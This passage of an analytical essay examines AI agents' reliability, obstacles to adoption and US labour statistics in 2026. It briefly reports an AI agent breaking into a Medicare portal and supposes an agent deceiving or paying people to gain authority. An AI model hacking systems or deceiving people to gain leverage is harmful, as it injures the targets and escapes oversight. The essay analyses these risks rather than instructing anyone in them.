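The first two causes would together produce a gap of at least 50 times, so they can't both apply in full. But a gap of 33 times could exist even if benchmarks measured the underlying skill accurately. Naam's practical point still holds after all the replies. A manager who expects a system with a six-hour benchmark horizon to handle six hours of the office's own work will be badly disappointed.

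Naam adds that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's figures suggest why. On the same curve, the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours and 20 minutes in October, while the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 17. Agents' ability to finish longer tasks apparently improved much faster than their reliability on short ones. A fixed share of impossible requests could produce the same pattern, because it would hold down the 80% horizon however much the agents improved.

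### Fifty steps or twenty tries

How much reliability matters depends on whether one mistake ruins the job or the agent can try again. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the job, it completes 61% of 50-step jobs (0.99⁵⁰). An agent that fails on 90% of its tries still has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.9²⁰), which is enough when the job needs only one success.

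Much paid work resembles the 50-step job. A client who orders a set of accounts needs all of it to be right, and one early error can make the later figures wrong.

Some attacks, like the 20 tries, need only occasional success. A criminal who sends thousands of fraudulent emails needs only a few people to believe them, and loses almost nothing when the rest fail. Searches for software flaws, drug candidates and proofs work the same way when someone can recognise a success with little effort. A model can therefore be valuable to a thief or a mathematician while it is still too unreliable to keep a company's books. But a spy who has to stay hidden for months needs reliability, as an accountant does, because one mistake can end the operation.

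In practice, though, repeated attempts are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model that attempts the same task several times usually succeeds every time or fails every time. Suppose the second agent succeeds 10% of the time because it can always break into one company in ten and never into the other nine. Twenty tries against a single company then have a 10% chance of at least one success, not 88%, while one try against each of 20 companies still has an 88% chance. Repeated attempts therefore help a criminal who will rob any company much more than a spy who wants one company's secrets.

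Clustered errors can help on long jobs. If the first agent made all its mistakes in the same 1% of jobs, it would get the other 99% right. But if it always failed at a step that every job required, it would never finish a job.

### Why contest results brought little automation

By the summer of 2025, AI systems had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet no large profession had handed over its work to them. A contest problem gives all the facts needed to solve it, but office work often depends on facts that nobody has written down, such as which supplier always delivers late or which sentence the client's lawyer will object to. An agent can't look these up, and it may not detect that it needs to ask.

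Checking takes time too. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people had to review it all. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and has time to review 25. If agents raise the number of changes to 60, the team can release only 25, so tripling its code increases the software it releases by only a quarter. OpenAI likewise expects bottlenecks to keep its overall research progress behind its measures of research activity.

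Someone must also pay for mistakes. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The sum was small, but an engineering firm that approved an unsafe bridge on a model's advice could lose far more than it saved by using the model. Such firms have good reason to have a qualified person make the final decision, even when the model is usually right.

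Larger gains often require a company to reorganise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) uses the example of factory electrification. Factory owners who only replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around electricity. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same meetings, approvals and hourly billing is like the factories that only replaced the engine. Contracts, training, security reviews and regulation add further delays, and each can take longer than the few months between model releases.

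Most of these limits apply to institutions that follow rules. Criminals do not need a regulator's approval or liability insurance, and they can steal a hospital's records without reorganising the hospital. Illegal uses can therefore give leverage sooner than legal uses that need the same level of skill. AI developers are another exception, because they own both the agents and the workplace and can change either quickly.

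### Gradual spread or a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations adopt a technology more slowly than laboratories improve it. They also expect people and institutions to keep control of most important decisions during that time. In November, METR reported that models still did poorly at judgement. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor was not surprised and said much more work was needed to understand open-ended tasks.

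Others expect a more sudden change. In 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that clever AI had not yet automated much work because, as METR's chart shows, the tasks it could complete were too short. He expects this obstacle to disappear once AI can complete long enough tasks, and he considers the point at which AI can do AI research crucial. Cotra's argument that agents might divide large software projects into parts they can finish also suggests a more sudden change.

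A simple calculation shows where the two views part. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $5 when an agent does it, and an uncaught failure costs $1,000. With success rate p, unsupervised use is cheaper when

5 + 1,000(1 − p) < 100

This requires p to exceed 90.5%. At 90% the company keeps its staff, but at 95% it saves $45 a task by automating. If most tasks had similar costs, a small improvement in models could quickly make it profitable to automate a large part of the economy.

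But the cost of failure varies widely between jobs. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time is already worth using if a failure costs $100, but it has to succeed more than 99.9% of the time if a failure costs $100,000. Because the thresholds vary so much, each new model makes some more tasks worth automating, and the overall change is gradual even if it is abrupt in particular jobs. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the cost of failure varies between jobs, and partly about whether agents will learn to catch their own errors, which would lower many thresholds at once.

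Events up to December 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is gradual better than a sudden change across the economy. Their view is a weaker guide to AI research, where the delays that slow a hospital or a bank mostly don't apply, and to hacking, where the user needs nobody's consent. Crossing a capability threshold could matter a great deal in those two fields even while most offices changed slowly.

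### When others resist

Hacking provides the best evidence that AI can change outcomes against someone's wishes. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal in 2026 obtained files that their owner wanted to keep private, and it did not need the government to adopt it first.

However, opponents react. When an agent in one business trial sent strangers unwanted messages, email providers blocked it. Software suppliers have repaired hundreds of flaws at a time using the same kinds of models as attackers. A benchmark holds such responses fixed, so a higher score overstates the gain in leverage when the other side also improves. If attackers and defenders both became twice as fast, the number of successful break-ins might hardly change. The gain is largest for whoever gets a stronger model first, or for someone who attacks people who lack the money or knowledge to respond.

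Some kinds of leverage also depend on authority that skill can't quickly replace. A court order works because police will enforce it, and a central bank moves markets because it can create money. An AI agent that reasons better than every judge still can't issue a ruling, so it would have to persuade, pay or deceive the people who can. Those are separate skills, and the evidence on how well AI systems perform each one is uncertain.

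### The economy in late 2026

If AI were already doing a large share of ordinary work, the effect should eventually show up in national statistics. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). A rate that low counts against mass unemployment from AI. It doesn't rule out smaller effects, because people who lose office jobs may find other work, retire or stop looking, and they wouldn't then count as unemployed. Interest rates, immigration and government spending also affect hiring.

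The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range over the past two years. This is not a surge, but it could include a real gain from AI that is hard to detect. Suppose AI made a quarter of all working hours 3% more productive within a year, roughly the time saving that Danish chatbot users reported. If workers turned all the saved time into output, output per hour would rise by 0.75%. Ordinary changes in demand and investment can easily move annual productivity growth by that much.

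Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to hires that employers never made, and names AI as a possible cause.

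The estimate of this gap assumes that the old trend would have continued. Many companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for it, and higher interest rates discouraged expansion. The timing also counts against AI as the only cause, because in April 2023 GPT-4 was a month old and agents could do almost no office work unaided. AI could still explain more of the shortfall in 2026 than in 2023, but its share cannot be determined from the total.

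Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. This count seems a more direct measure, but it relies on the reasons companies choose to give. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or it may avoid mentioning AI so as not to anger its staff. The count also leaves out people who were never hired, and reduced hiring seems to be the source of the white-collar shortfall.

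AI investment also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that employment in construction tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. National employment figures reflect both these gains and any jobs lost to AI, so the two effects can partly cancel out even though different people gain and lose.

None of these statistics includes a comparison group, because nobody can observe the United States without AI. Researchers could approximate one by following the pay, hiring and output of similar companies that adopted agents at different times, as the study of customer support workers did with a much weaker assistant. They would also need to record how much each company used its agents, since a company can buy access to a model without changing how work gets done.
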